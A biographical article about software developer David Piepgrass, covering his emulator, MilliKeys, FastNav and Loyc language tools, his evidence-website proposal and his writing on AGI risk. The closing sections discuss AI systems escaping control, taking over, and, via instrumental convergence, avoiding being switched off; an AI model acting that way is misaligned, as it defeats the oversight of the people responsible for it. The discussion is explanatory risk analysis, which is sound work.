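# David Piepgrass: software developer and writer on LessWrong as DPiepgrass

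## Who David Piepgrass is and what they have built for a living

David Piepgrass is a senior software developer in Canada who writes as DPiepgrass on the internet forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Their best-known technical project is Loyc, a set of open-source tools for building and connecting programming languages. Before and alongside Loyc, they wrote a game-console emulator, a keyboard for handheld computers, a vehicle navigation system and, most recently, water-management software for the oil and gas industry.

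Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. The Effective Altruism Forum, or EA Forum, serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the ways of doing the most good. Piepgrass practises earning to give, a familiar idea in that movement, by keeping an ordinary paid job in order to donate part of the income.

In a profile on the EA Forum, DPiepgrass admits that they came late to effective altruism and have long lacked interest in making money. They were interested in foundational software that markets fail to build because almost all of its benefit would go to people other than the buyer. Piepgrass knows of no funding for such work outside academia. An undated copy of the profile shows 112 comments and 509 karma, the forum's score of readers' votes.

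### The programmer and the forum writer

Piepgrass's own pages connect the forum account to the programmer. The EA Forum profile lists loyc.net and several other Loyc sites as the writer's open-source projects. The GitHub account "qwertie", which holds Piepgrass's code, lists the handle @DPiepgrass and the personal site david.loyc.net. On the EA Forum, DPiepgrass has given the same site and listed a Super Nintendo emulator, the MilliKeys keyboard and the FastNav navigation system as past work.

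The MilliKeys home page, *MilliKeys Graffiti Replacement for Palm handhelds* (Piepgrass, 2003), has a copyright notice at the bottom with the full name David Piepgrass, beside a link to "Qwertie's Page". FastNav's author also blogged as Qwertie. The evidence for the emulator is a little thinner because its author signed only as Qwertie, but the handle matches, and Piepgrass later claimed to have written such a program.

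### The Super Nintendo emulator

Piepgrass wrote SNEqr, an emulator that let MS-DOS computers run games made for the Super Nintendo Entertainment System (SNES), a console of the early 1990s. The user supplied a ROM image, a file containing a copy of a game cartridge's contents. Qwertie explained in *SNEqr* that the program approximated the behaviour of the console's circuits rather than reproducing them. Nintendo had not disclosed everything about the machine, so Piepgrass relied on what hobbyist programmers had discovered by trial and error.

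To make the emulator fast, Piepgrass wrote the part that imitates the console's processor in assembly language alone, the human-readable form of a processor's instructions. Each assembly part also had a slower but more portable C++ version. The emulator drew the picture one line at a time, which matters because games on this console can change the screen settings partway down a frame. Players could save a game at any moment and step back to an earlier one after a mistake. But the emulator had no sound, transparency effects or Mode 7, the display mode used for the console's 3D-like scenes. It also could not run games that relied on extra chips in the cartridge, such as *Star Fox* and *Super Mario Kart*. The description is undated, but Piepgrass's use of MS-DOS and the Watcom compiler suggests the 1990s.

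The work on the emulator also produced a hardware manual. Qwertie (2024), in *Qwertie's SNES Documentation Plus DMA Revision 6 (2.1)*, set out to improve on an earlier hobbyist guide, "Yoshi's doc", for game developers and emulator authors alike. The year belongs to a mirror copy; the text itself is undated and probably much older. It describes how the console stores pictures as tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, and gives formulas for finding them in memory. For a background tile the formula is:

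address = (base location × 8,192) + (8 × colour depth × tile number)

With base location 1, a colour depth of 4 bits (16 colours) and tile number 1, the tile begins at byte 8,192 + 32 = 8,224. A sprite, or moving figure, of 32 by 32 pixels needs four rows of four tiles. Each row must start 16 tiles, or 512 bytes, after the start of the row above. Piepgrass first presents the sixteen tiles as sitting roughly side by side in memory, then corrects this. The gaps between rows leave room for three more sprites of the same size, whose rows interleave with those of the first.

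Piepgrass wrote that they were "sorta guessing" about one sprite setting and had no information on another, and they asked readers to report errors. The opening note mistakenly uses "big-endian" (with a question mark) instead of "little-endian" for numbers stored with the least significant byte first, but its description of the byte order is clear enough for a programmer to follow.

### MilliKeys

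Palm handhelds of the period had no physical keyboard. Their owners wrote simplified letters with a stylus, one at a time, in a touch-sensitive area below the display, and a system called Graffiti recognized them. MilliKeys turned that area into a keyboard. Users printed the keys on a sticker, stuck it over the area, and tapped the keys with the stylus. The keys were larger than those of Palm's on-screen keyboard and took up none of the display.

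In MilliKeys, tapping a key typed a lowercase letter. For other characters, the user pressed the stylus on a key, slid it in one of eight directions and lifted it. Each key could therefore have up to nine characters or actions, as Piepgrass explained in the *Programmer's Notes*. In the built-in layout, an upward stroke typed a capital, a downward stroke on the top row typed a number, and a leftward stroke on either of the bottom two rows deleted the previous character. Longer strokes across the area could start a program or enter a series of keys.

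Users could edit all of this on the handheld. A layout had up to five rows, each with its own height, key width and alignment, and users could export it as a plain-text memo for others to import. Piepgrass later set up a page for users' layouts. A rival program, DotHack, already put keys on the writing area, but it used less of the available space than MilliKeys and, to Piepgrass's regret, its source code was not available.

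The software needed the position of each key printed on the sticker, and few people would place the sticker perfectly straight. Piepgrass spent most of ten hours on the calibration feature, by their own account in MilliKeys' *Readme File*. The handheld had no trigonometric functions, so they described the sticker's position with six numbers instead of an angle: two each for its origin, size and skew. Converting a point on the screen into a point on the keyboard was simple. The reverse conversion required solving four simultaneous equations, which broke down as the rotation approached 90 degrees. Piepgrass handled that case by swapping the horizontal and vertical coordinates, so that even a sideways sticker would work.

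MilliKeys could also share the area with Graffiti. In one mode, it tracked the angle of the line from the pen's starting point to its current position. If that angle changed by about 34 degrees after the first 10 pixels, MilliKeys treated the stroke as handwriting and left it to Graffiti.

Palm's documentation had little detail on how the system recorded pen movements, so Piepgrass tested it in a Palm emulator. They drew roughly the same circle several times, taking about 2.5 seconds each time, and varied how often the program checked the pen. Checking every second recorded 3 points, every half second 5, and every 50 milliseconds 22. Further trials indicated that the system function for reading the pen took points from a stored queue, not from the hardware, so a program that fell behind could keep treating the pen as down after the user had lifted it. Piepgrass cautioned that a real device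 might behave differently.

Few people used the result. At version 0.9.0, Piepgrass estimated that it had about three users, including themselves. By version 1.0.0, two owners of a Kyocera phone had donated $35 in total, more than half of everything the project had earned. According to the notes for version 1.0.2, downloads had fallen to "abysmal levels". The home page now has a notice that the project ended many years ago.

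### FastNav

Piepgrass wrote FastNav at Mentor Engineering, which Trapeze Group later acquired. It is a commercial mapping component that other programs can use to show maps and plan routes without an internet connection. Qwertie (2013), in *The FastNav® GIS mapping component*, reported that it was first deployed more than five years earlier, which means 2008 or before. By 2013 it was part of Trapeze's software on mobile devices in taxis, buses and other commercial fleets.

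Like a car navigation unit, the component followed the vehicle on a map, looked up addresses, gave spoken directions at each turn and calculated a new route when the driver left the old one. Version 2.0 let other software block a road or add a delay that the route planner would take into account. Piepgrass has since described FastNav as having traffic-sensitive routing. This is accurate for the planner, but the traffic data had to come from elsewhere, and in 2013 Piepgrass was still suggesting a licensed TomTom feed as a possible source.

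Piepgrass wrote the post because the company had never sold FastNav to other businesses and, they said, no page on the internet mentioned it. They believed it could undercut competing products, whose licence fees they considered far too high. They called its routing performance excellent and its drawing speed competitive. They gave no measurements to support these judgements, and the post invited prospective customers to get in touch.

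A reader who was introducing FastNav at a transit operation gave a more mixed account in 2017. Drivers complained of a slight lag that often made them miss turns, and the vehicle's icon moved jerkily across the map. Piepgrass replied that they had designed the spoken directions to compensate for a delay of about one second. Their best guess was that other programs on the device were taking processor time that FastNav needed, perhaps because Trapeze had tested only on newer hardware. Piepgrass had left Trapeze in 2015 and could do little about the problem.

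### Water-management software and small code

Piepgrass described a more recent job in a notice on the EA Forum seeking a new colleague. They were working for a small Canadian software company, whose staff normally work remotely, on a product that manages water for the oil and gas industry. They called the product typical Alberta software and "not that interesting", though they thought its code was well organized and its user interface attractive. They estimated that they had written about 75% of it. The notice probably dates from 2025 or later, since it uses the term "vibe coding", which came into use early that year.

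After more than four years of work, the core product served three submarkets and had about 125,000 lines of code, excluding tests and blank lines. Piepgrass wrote that many or most developers would have needed 500,000. Piepgrass summed up their approach as a preference for "appropriately small code", which does not mean the fewest possible lines. About 10,000 of the lines are comments, the notes programmers leave for human readers, and Piepgrass would have liked more. They also thought the total would have been lower with full control of the product.

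The figure of 500,000 comes from Piepgrass's experience of how other developers work, and there is no second version of the product to compare with. Line counts are also a rough measure, because they depend on the programming language and on how much a program relies on existing libraries. This product relies on them a good deal, using Leaflet for maps, Chart.js for charts and HiGHS for optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of constraints. Reusing libraries is an ordinary way to keep a program small, but it also means that the product depends on more code than its own 125,000 lines.

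Outside the job, Piepgrass has pursued the same aim with SyncLib, an open-source project meant to reduce the repetitive code that programmers write to convert a program's data into a form they can store or send. The project had gone unfinished for more than three years for lack of time.

For the new position, Piepgrass required strong skills in C# or TypeScript, the product's main programming languages, and wanted someone able to move between different styles of programming. They listed vibe coding (describing a program in ordinary language and having an AI model write the code) among the desirable extras "because I don't know how". They added that the new hire could probably be paid to do some AI research.

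## The Loyc project: tools for building and connecting programming languages

Loyc, short for "Language of your choice", began in 2007 as Piepgrass's spare-time attempt to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A compiler normally accepts one language, and only that language's designers can add features to it. Piepgrass's *Loyc design issues* (2007) describes a single compiler that would accept several languages and let anybody add features to them. The compiler was still mostly a design at the time. Piepgrass had bought the domain name a few months earlier and named the project after it, because the domains for most acronyms were already taken.

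Piepgrass later explained the motive in a LessWrong comment. Popular languages do not work well together, they wrote, so programmers keep rewriting the same software in each one and rarely do it well. These languages are also hard to extend. In 2006 Piepgrass had made a prototype, for a language few people used, that worked out the units of measurement in a program's calculations. About 14 years later, they still knew of no popular language with a similar feature.

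When anybody can add features, those features can be hard to combine, a problem Piepgrass was already working on in 2007. Suppose one programmer adds an "unless" statement, which runs code when a condition is false, and another adds a way to write a function once and produce copies of it for different types of number. If each addition had to name the others it could be combined with, nobody could use "unless" inside the copied function, since neither programmer knew of the other's work. Piepgrass's answer was to sort statements into categories, such as those allowed inside a function, so that additions could refer to a category instead of to each other.

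### From one compiler to separate tools

In April 2013, two days before publishing *The Loyc tree and prefix notation in EC#* (2013), Piepgrass wrote on the same blog that Loyc was "too big a project for one person". Piepgrass had lacked the time and had not worked out how to make a fully extensible system, so in August 2012 they restarted with a more modest list of improvements to Microsoft's language C#. They went part-time at work to make room for it.

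Nothing on the list met one of the most common requests from C# programmers, which was to have objects signal automatically that their data had changed. Doing this by hand took about ten extra lines of code per property. Piepgrass did not want to build in a feature for this one purpose, and programmers would also want it to behave in different ways. After studying LISP, an old family of languages known for letting programmers extend them, Piepgrass decided to give C# programmers a way to write such features themselves, which made much of the original list unnecessary.

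Piepgrass had just begun the new parser when they rediscovered Nemerle, a language similar to C# that already had this ability in a more powerful form. They considered stopping work on their own language but carried on with Loyc. Several links on Nemerle's website were broken, most of its remaining developers seemed to be Russian speakers, and the only early reply came from someone who could not understand Piepgrass's English.

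The tools that came out of this work depend on parsers, syntax trees and macros. A parser reads source code and records its structure as a syntax tree. In 2 + 3 × 4, the multiplication comes first, so the tree is an addition with two branches, one for the number 2 and one for 3 × 4. A macro is a rule for replacing part of a syntax tree before the compiler receives the code, which lets the programmer write a short form that the macro expands into a longer one.

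### Loyc trees

Most compilers have a different data structure for each construct in their language, so a loop, an addition and a variable declaration all have their own. A Loyc tree has far fewer. In CodeProject's *LLLPG, Loyc trees, and LES, oh my!* (2013), Piepgrass gave three kinds of node:

- an identifier, which is a name
- a literal, which is a value such as a number or a piece of text
- a call, which has a target and a list of arguments

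An addition is a call to "+" with two arguments. A loop or a class definition is also a call, with its parts as the arguments. Any node can have attributes, which are themselves Loyc trees and hold extra information, such as whether other parts of the program may use a function. Each node also records where in the source file it came from. This design replaced a slightly older one from April 2013 that used two parallel trees. Piepgrass abandoned the older design partly for simplicity.

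An identifier in a Loyc tree can be any string, even one containing a line break, so that names from every language will fit. The idea for Loyc trees comes from LISP, which stores a program as nested lists. In a LISP list the function's name is the first item, whereas a Loyc tree separates the target from the arguments, as most other languages do.

To translate a program between languages, a tool would parse it into a Loyc tree and change the tree step by step until it was valid in the new language. The common format makes those steps easier to write, but a programmer still has to write them. Two languages may both have classes whose trees look alike but which behave differently when the program runs. Piepgrass conceded to members of Future of Coding, an online community interested in new ways of programming, that the trees' generality has a drawback, because they are not specialized for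 any one compiler's needs.

### LES

LES, or Loyc Expression Syntax, represents Loyc trees as text that people can read and programs can exchange. PLDB's *LES*, an entry in a database of programming languages, includes the phrase "JSON for code". JSON is a common text format that websites use to send data such as names, numbers and lists to a browser. According to the package description in NuGet's *Loyc.Syntax 30.5.0*, LES is a superset of JSON, so valid JSON is also valid LES. The additional notation looks like code in languages such as C# and Java.

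LES has no keywords, the reserved words such as "if" that have a fixed meaning in most languages. On the project's old wiki, Piepgrass used this expression within a longer line:

```
if z > 0 z else 0
```

A programmer would read it as "z if z is greater than zero, otherwise 0". The LES parser has no such understanding. It joins z, > and 0 into one expression, because > is an operator, but finds no operator between the other items. It therefore divides the text into five expressions: `if`, `z > 0`, `z`, `else` and `0`. By rule, `if` becomes the target of a call and the other four become its arguments. Operators are calls as well, so `z > 0` becomes a call to `>`. Without the punctuation that LES uses to mark operator names, the result is:

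```
if(>(z, 0), z, else, 0)
```

As a tree, it has all three kinds of node:

```
call to "if"
    call to ">"
        identifier z
        literal 0
    identifier z
    identifier else
    literal 0
```

The parser treats "else" as just another name here, so it would accept a misspelling. The program that receives the tree determines what "if" and "else" mean. People can therefore invent statements that look like part of a language without changing the parser.

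The same rule makes some mistakes hard to notice. If a programmer forgets the semicolon after `a = Foo(b)` and writes `c = d;` on the next line, the parser that Piepgrass described would read both lines as `a = Foo(b, c = d)`. Piepgrass thought this "pretty dangerous" and planned a warning for suspicious line breaks, but had not yet added it. The library now supports two versions, LES2 and LES3, and some of the punctuation has changed since the wiki was written.

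### LLLPG

Writing a parser by hand is slow, so programmers often use a parser generator, which writes the parser for them. In 2007, Piepgrass tried to use one called ANTLR. They bought the book about it in May but could not get the software to work, and by July they had found several bugs in the code it produced. They wrote, "I'll make my own ANTLR," before any of the rest of Loyc existed. To learn how a generator should work, they wrote a grammar and translated it into C# by hand, as mechanically as they could.

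The eventual result was LLLPG, the Loyc LL(k) Parser Generator. It takes a grammar, which is a set of rules describing which texts are valid. In an example from Enhanced C#'s *LeMP Home Page*, the rules define an email address as a series of permitted characters, perhaps with dots between them, followed by an @ sign and the parts of a domain name. LLLPG turns these rules into C# code that checks an address and splits it into the user name and the domain.

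That code is a recursive-descent parser, in which each rule becomes a function that calls the functions for the rules it mentions. When a rule has several alternatives, the parser chooses one by looking ahead at the next few symbols, rather than trying an alternative and going back if it fails. The k in LL(k) is the maximum number of symbols it looks at, which the programmer can set separately for each rule. If two alternatives fit the same text, LLLPG warns the programmer and gives an example. The programmer can then add a condition to choose between them, and that condition can look ahead without limit.

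Piepgrass wrote 410 lines of grammar for LES, which LLLPG expanded into 2,066 lines of C#. The complete LES parser also needed more than 1,300 lines of other code.

Piepgrass compared LLLPG's features and syntax with those of ANTLR version 2, and a later package description calls LLLPG's features "better". That is a fairly modest standard, since the version that frustrated Piepgrass in 2007 was already ANTLR 3. In 2013 Piepgrass accepted that they could not match ANTLR's range of features, which its author had been developing for almost 20 years. They aimed instead for a tool that was easy to learn and produced fast, readable code that needed no special library to run.

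At that stage LLLPG could not read a grammar written as text, because that requires a parser, so Piepgrass wrote the early grammars as C# expressions. LLLPG now generates the parsers for LES, Enhanced C# and its own grammar language.

### LeMP

LeMP, the Lexical Macro Processor, takes a source file, parses it into a Loyc tree, applies macros to the tree and writes the result out as code. A small example from its home page concerns the "using" lines at the top of a C# file, which tell the compiler where to find the libraries the file needs. With LeMP a programmer can write:

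```
using Loyc(.Collections, .MiniTest, .Syntax);
```

Plain C# would reject this line. LeMP's macro recognizes the pattern, joins "Loyc" to each of the three names in brackets and replaces the line with:

```
using Loyc.Collections;
using Loyc.MiniTest;
using Loyc.Syntax;
```

Programmers can also define their own macros. In another of Piepgrass's examples, a macro contains two short functions for working with a range of numbers, with a placeholder for the number type. The programmer then requests versions for three types, and LeMP writes out all six functions. Macros can also run ordinary C# code while LeMP processes a file. Piepgrass used this to scan a class and add a list of its functions' names to the output.

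LeMP could process any language, not just C#, for which somebody had written a parser and a printer (the part that turns a tree back into code) based on Loyc trees. But Piepgrass noted on the home page of Enhanced C# that no one volunteered to write them for other languages. LLLPG is the largest macro that comes with LeMP, so a programmer can put a grammar in the middle of a C# file.

### Enhanced C#

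Enhanced C# combines the other tools. Its parser accepts almost all existing C# code as well as added syntax. LeMP's macros rewrite the added syntax, and a printer produces plain C# that Microsoft's compiler accepts.

To write a class that safely stores a person's name, date of birth and list of children, a C# programmer declares three properties, lists them again as inputs to a constructor (the code that sets up a new object), and copies each input into its property. In Enhanced C#, the programmer declares the properties once, inside the constructor's list of inputs. The Enhanced C# parser accepts declarations there, although standard C# does not, and a macro then moves them to their usual place and adds the missing lines.

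Piepgrass called Enhanced C# a "gimmick" and not the best language they could design. They thought many good languages spread slowly because switching is risky for a business with a lot of existing code. Enhanced C# avoids most of that risk. A programmer can use it for a single file, colleagues can build the project without installing it, and anyone who stops using it can keep the generated C#, including the comments. One drawback is that the editor cannot offer its usual suggestions as the programmer types.

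A more basic limit is that the macros have access to the structure of the code but not to what its names refer to or what type of data each variable holds. Programmers using the feature that creates a variable in the middle of a function call must therefore write out a type that a full compiler could work out. Another feature relies on a rough rule, interpreting a symbol by whether the word before it starts with a capital letter. In the Enhanced C# (2016) introduction, Piepgrass admitted that he was building as many features as possible from macros to put off the "proper compiler". At the time, three of the six planned groups of features existed.

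### How far the project got

Piepgrass recorded the state of the work on 10 November 2016 in Enhanced C#'s *Project Status & Task List* (2016). The parser and printer handled most of C# and most of the planned additions, and LeMP was "mostly done, working well". Enhanced C# lacked semantic analysis, where a compiler works out what names and types mean, and a back end, which produces code for the machine. Another developer, Jonathan VDC, was writing a compiler for Enhanced C# using Flame, a separate set of compiler libraries.

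Piepgrass had not started the two projects that mattered most to the original aim of connecting languages. One was a standard library that programmers could use to write for several languages at once. The other was a common intermediate language, with defined meanings as well as a common tree format, that tools could use to translate between existing languages. As a result, Loyc had become much more useful for extending C# than for connecting it to other languages.

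LeMP gained the ability to run C# code during processing later, since that feature was still on the 2016 to-do list. The version list in NuGet's *LeMP 30.5.0* has one release in June 2022, three in 2024 and then none for 21 months. Piepgrass wrote in the EA Forum job notice, probably during that gap, that they "used to build" Loyc. But they published four more releases in July 2026 and two in November, the latest on 18 November.

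The project now includes SyncLib, the data-conversion library that Piepgrass had earlier left unfinished. Its release instructions include notes for AI agents, listing the steps they can carry out without Piepgrass's passwords or a Windows computer. The description of Enhanced C# has barely changed and still lists only the "front end" as done.

### Reception and Piepgrass's explanation

Loyc found a small audience. In October 2024, its main GitHub repository had 177 stars (bookmarks) and 25 forks (copies made by other users), according to Ecosyste.ms. On NuGet, the most downloaded recent version of the library containing Loyc trees and LES has 18,709 downloads, and the most downloaded recent version of LeMP has 5,086. One person or automated system can download a package many times, so these figures don't measure the number of users. A few outside projects have built on the tools, including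 Flame and a compiler called Backlang, but NuGet lists no popular GitHub project that uses either package.

LES was the hardest part of Loyc to get people interested in. Piepgrass (2014) wrote on the old wiki that no one had seemed interested when they introduced it, "but I still have big hopes". In 2016 they tried to discuss it with the community group for WebAssembly, a format for running fast programs in web browsers. They later argued to language designers at Future of Coding that any compiler could use LES to display its internal data or exchange code with other tools.

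Around the end of 2020, Piepgrass wrote in the LessWrong discussion that nobody in the WebAssembly group had disagreed with the arguments and nobody at Future of Coding had shown interest. The lack of disagreement is weak evidence for the arguments, since Piepgrass also wrote that most of the group had not taken part in the conversation. The remark about Future of Coding is slightly too harsh, because at least one member asked how Loyc compared with Roslyn, Microsoft's C# compiler.

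Piepgrass made the case again by adapting the short description on JSON's website to fit LES. Everyone seemed to accept that a common format for data was useful, so Piepgrass was puzzled that the same argument for code "falls flat". A commenter replied that every web application has to send data between the browser and the server, while few developers ever need to pass code between applications, and those who do can often use JavaScript, as the database CouchDB does. Piepgrass had also written that it is usually irrelevant that JSON is valid JavaScript, because running it as code is unsafe. The commenter disagreed, having found this useful for testing, and expected that many of JSON's early users had run it as code.

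The reply is right about the difference between the two formats. JSON solved a problem that millions of programmers already had, and it was useful to a single team from the first day. LES becomes valuable mainly when many compilers and tools support it, so early adopters would get little in return for their work. Piepgrass's best examples of its use involve compiler writers, a small group who usually already have their own tree format.

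Piepgrass had a broader explanation for the slow progress, which was money. Since markets would not pay for such software, as their EA Forum profile argues, they called on LessWrong for government funding of "open engineering", which would pay people to produce working software instead of academic papers. A universal basic income might also help, they thought, especially if it let them find one other person to work with. They had noticed long before that most successful projects have at least two authors, and had never found a second one willing to work on Loyc for nothing. By this account they had quit their job in 2014 to spend more time on the project, which "turned out to be a huge mistake". (They elsewhere gave 2015 as the year they left Trapeze.)

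The argument about funding explains well why one person working in their free time did not finish a compiler, but it explains less well why so few people used the finished parts, which were free and, by Piepgrass's account, well documented. Piepgrass themselves had cited Ruby, Python and Vue as successful projects that their creators started on their own. Piepgrass could not say what those projects had that Loyc lacked, and called the indifference to their work "one of life's mysteries".

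## How Piepgrass came to write on the forums and about AI risk

Piepgrass has called themselves a "rationalist EA", a member of both communities that meet on the two forums. Rationalists try to reason more accurately, often by treating a belief as a probability that should change with the evidence. By March 2023 Piepgrass had been a rationalist for about five years. They had read *Rationality: A-Z*, a long collection of Yudkowsky's essays, and the most popular essays of Scott Alexander, a blogger well known among rationalists. They came late to effective altruism.

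They also spend a lot of time countering misinformation, a problem they think effective altruists have largely ignored. They argued for some years with people who dismiss global warming, and later followed the war in Ukraine closely. Some people spread falsehoods for money, as tobacco companies did about lung cancer, but Piepgrass thinks social motives are much more common. They have admitted they don't really know how to counter socially motivated misinformation.

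### A website for weighing evidence

Piepgrass proposed a way to make facts easier to check. They first posted the idea in an answer to someone's question, but the answer received no votes or comments. More than a year later, in March 2023, they published a full version on both forums, titled *Let's make the truth easier to find*. It describes a public website, which Piepgrass called the "evidence dump", where volunteers would collect evidence and build arguments from it. Software would then estimate which conclusions the evidence supports.

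Piepgrass complained that a person who investigates a false claim has nowhere to publish the result where others will find it. False claims can also pay better than corrections. Piepgrass believed that two popular opponents of vaccines might be earning over a million dollars a year on the newsletter platform Substack. A rebuttal of another opponent's most important claim had 363 "claps" on Medium, which lets each reader clap up to 50 times, so Piepgrass could only be sure that at least eight people had liked it. Piepgrass expected AI to make things worse by producing fake images, fake video and large amounts of plausible nonsense.

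The site would accept eyewitness accounts as well as short summaries of claims from elsewhere. One of Piepgrass's sample entries covers a 2009 survey in which 75 of 77 climate specialists, or 97%, agreed that human activity was significantly changing global temperatures. The survey included 79 such specialists, and Piepgrass thinks the two not counted in the 77 never answered this question because they had already denied that temperatures were rising. Counting them as disagreeing gives 75 out of 79, or 95%. The site would store this interpretation separately from the summary so that users could dispute either one on its own.

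Users could then combine claims into an argument, which Piepgrass called an analysis. Their example has three premises:

- humans have been adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere
- natural sources and sinks, such as oceans and plants, together absorb more of it than they release each year
- there are no other major emitters

If all three are true, humans are responsible for the increase. Each of the first two premises would have its own references, and other analyses could use the conclusion as a premise. Anyone could add a paper the author had left out, which would make it harder to support a conclusion by picking only the convenient studies.

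Piepgrass used ivermectin, a drug against parasitic worms that some people took for Covid, to explain how the site should handle conflicting studies. Counting the papers on each side would favour the drug, even though some of the papers were fraudulent, others used poor methods, and some patients may have improved because the drug cured them of worms. The site would therefore compare explanations. One might be that ivermectin works against Covid, and another that it works against worms and so helps Covid patients who have them. Users would rate how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and the site would rank the best-fitting explanation first.

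Users and sources would have reputations. If the community accepted an argument that a source was unreliable, the source's score would fall, and so would the ratings of every analysis that relied on it.

Piepgrass wanted the software to estimate how likely a claim is to be true, but had no method for this central calculation. "Here's where I'm stumped", they wrote. Part of the difficulty was how to count repeated reports. They asked other rationalists whether it is one piece of evidence or two if Alice reports something and then Bob reports the same thing. Suppose Alice's report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, even odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. Bob's report raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, if he found out independently and is equally reliable, but leaves them at 3 to 1 if he is only repeating what Alice told him.

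A site with millions of users would have this problem constantly, since many users would have read the same articles. Piepgrass criticized the question-and-answer sites Stack Overflow and Quora for ranking answers by readers' opinions. The evidence dump would also depend on readers' votes, but on narrower questions, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Narrower questions might discourage people from voting for their own side but would not stop them, and Piepgrass expected some users to lie.

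### The response on the forums

Several readers on LessWrong doubted the proposal or its examples. One reader of *Let's make the truth easier to find* found the examples suspiciously political and asked how Piepgrass's own search for truth was going. Piepgrass called the search frustrating and said they wanted the tool as much for themselves as for anyone else. They also argued that most important matters have a large political component, so a site that avoided politics would miss the cases where people most need help.

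Another reader accepted that better evidence could settle a question about the climate, but not one about the war in Ukraine, because two people could know all the facts about the war and still disagree about which risks were worth taking. Piepgrass replied that hardly anyone works out climate science from first principles either. In both cases people mostly have to decide whom to trust, which they can do by checking whether a source is honest about details. This is a good defence of using the site for disputed facts, such as who voted to remove a president. It doesn't answer the reader's point about choices between bad options, and Piepgrass accepted that some disagreements would remain even if everyone had the facts.

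The thread then became an argument about Ukraine in which people cited little evidence. Piepgrass took this as an example of why the site was needed. Piepgrass also noticed from the votes that some people were "actively opposed" to the idea, and found it disturbing that LessWrong might have no interest in such projects.

Readers on the EA Forum were even less interested. One commenter on Piepgrass's *Let's make the truth easier to find* had expected more comments and offered to help. Piepgrass answered that it was "one of the least popular ideas around" and wrote, "I'm confused too." Other readers offered explanations. One said that most people visited the forum for quick insights from writers they already trusted. Another thought the site could be valuable but would be very hard to build and unlikely to make money for years, and suggested that Piepgrass join a forecasting organization such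 as Metaculus instead.

Another reader suggested trying to change Wikipedia. Piepgrass replied that Wikipedia excludes original research and aims for a single text representing the mainstream view, whereas the evidence dump would keep false claims and show why people had rejected them. They also wondered whether copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could be the system's first users and reveal its flaws before people arrived.

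The readers' practical explanations are more convincing than Piepgrass's suggestion that effective altruists might think the truth is easy to find. The post was long, its author was not well known, and the proposal lacked both a method for its main calculation and a plan for attracting users. Like LES, the site would be of little use until many people used it. Piepgrass knew most of this. They had asked for a co-founder, a smaller first product and a way to pay for it, and had titled one section "This won't happen". But after the November 2024 American election they were still asking why effective altruists had not been interested.

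Piepgrass also disliked downvoting. In 2024 they complained on LessWrong about unexplained downvotes, and a moderator replied that these were probably just noise in the voting. On the EA Forum, Piepgrass wrote that a downvote conveys only hostility, unlike criticism, which can help a person grow. The recipient can't tell whether the downvote came from a fellow member or from somebody who dislikes the whole community.

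### An argument about AGI for general readers

AI had a small part in the 2023 proposal. Piepgrass hoped the site would teach AI researchers something about how systems arrive at false beliefs, but was unsure whether making AGI better at finding the truth would make it less dangerous or more. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

They explained their view of that danger in "GPT5 won't be what kills us all", an article for a general audience. The title suggests that Piepgrass wrote it before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It had almost no readers at first. They shared it on the EA Forum the following year, after a writer who favours rapid AI development deleted a conversation with them on Substack. Piepgrass says the writer had mostly ignored them, so they decided to try "a friendlier audience".

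Piepgrass thinks most of the risk comes from the possibility that intelligence needs little computing power. They doubt that the first AGI will be the most worrying one. They think the greater problem is that it will lead to others, as competition encourages people to build more AGIs with more varied designs. Piepgrass did not consider this view new and mainly wanted to explain it well. Their synopsis gives these conclusions without the reasoning, but the likely reasons are fairly easy to infer.

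Suppose running one AI as capable as a person takes 10,000 specialized chips. A data centre with 100,000 chips could then run ten such AIs. If it takes one chip, the same data centre could run 100,000, and a small company or a criminal group could run several. Governments can watch a few very large data centres, but they can't watch every office with a computer. An AI that needed little hardware could also copy itself to other machines more easily, and its owners could use the spare computing power to make it more capable. If AGI instead needs nearly all the computing power a large company can buy, the supply of chips would limit how quickly it could spread or improve.

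The first AGI will probably come from a large developer with many people watching it. Its success would show competitors that AGI is possible and give them some idea of how to build it. Some would have less money or patience for safety work, and each new design could fail in a way that earlier tests did not cover. The total risk could therefore be high even if the first system were fairly safe. As an illustration, if each of 50 designs had an independent 2% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Real designs would not be fully independent, because they would share many methods and therefore many faults.

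The argument depends on other AGIs having time to appear after the first. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a LessWrong post from April 2023, begins with the claim that AGI able to do science and engineering would probably far outperform humans immediately or very soon. If that is right, the first system could take control before any competitor finished a second, and Piepgrass would be wrong to worry less about the first. If progress is slower, people might use earlier AGIs to detect or stop dangerous later ones. That possibility is the best reason to think that having more AGIs might not be so bad, but Piepgrass's synopsis does not cover it.

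Piepgrass left out some of the usual terms to make the article easy to read. They relied on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, without naming it. An AI that has to cure a disease and one that has to win at chess would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish if somebody switched it off. Piepgrass also left implicit the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI to want what its makers intend. They presented the danger as machines being "too much" like humans. The article begins with human consciousness as an analogy, and Piepgrass later clarified that it was not a claim about whether machines are conscious.

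These choices suit a reader who has never heard of alignment, since everyone knows that people compete and protect themselves. But such a reader may reasonably ask why developers wouldn't just leave out the dangerous human traits. The answer is that developers do not yet know how to choose an AI's goals reliably, which is the alignment problem. The comparison with humans could also lead readers to think that an AI must be hostile to be dangerous. In the usual argument, it is enough that the AI is indifferent to people and wants the resources they depend on.

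### The "List of Lethalities"

A reader on the EA Forum asked whether the article responded to the classic arguments for AI risk, such as those in philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* or Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities". Piepgrass had not read Bostrom's book but expected it to contain the standard ideas. They had not used Yudkowsky's list because they found it "annoyingly incomplete and unconvincing". They knew of nothing by Yudkowsky that was both clear and complete, and asked for suggestions.

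The list is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 LessWrong post with 43 numbered points about why AGI is likely to kill everyone. In the last points, Yudkowsky wrote that AI safety researchers were making no real progress, that nobody had a workable plan, and that no one else had been able to write such a list. Yudkowsky was also certain that some of the analysis was mistaken, though not necessarily in a way that should give anyone hope.

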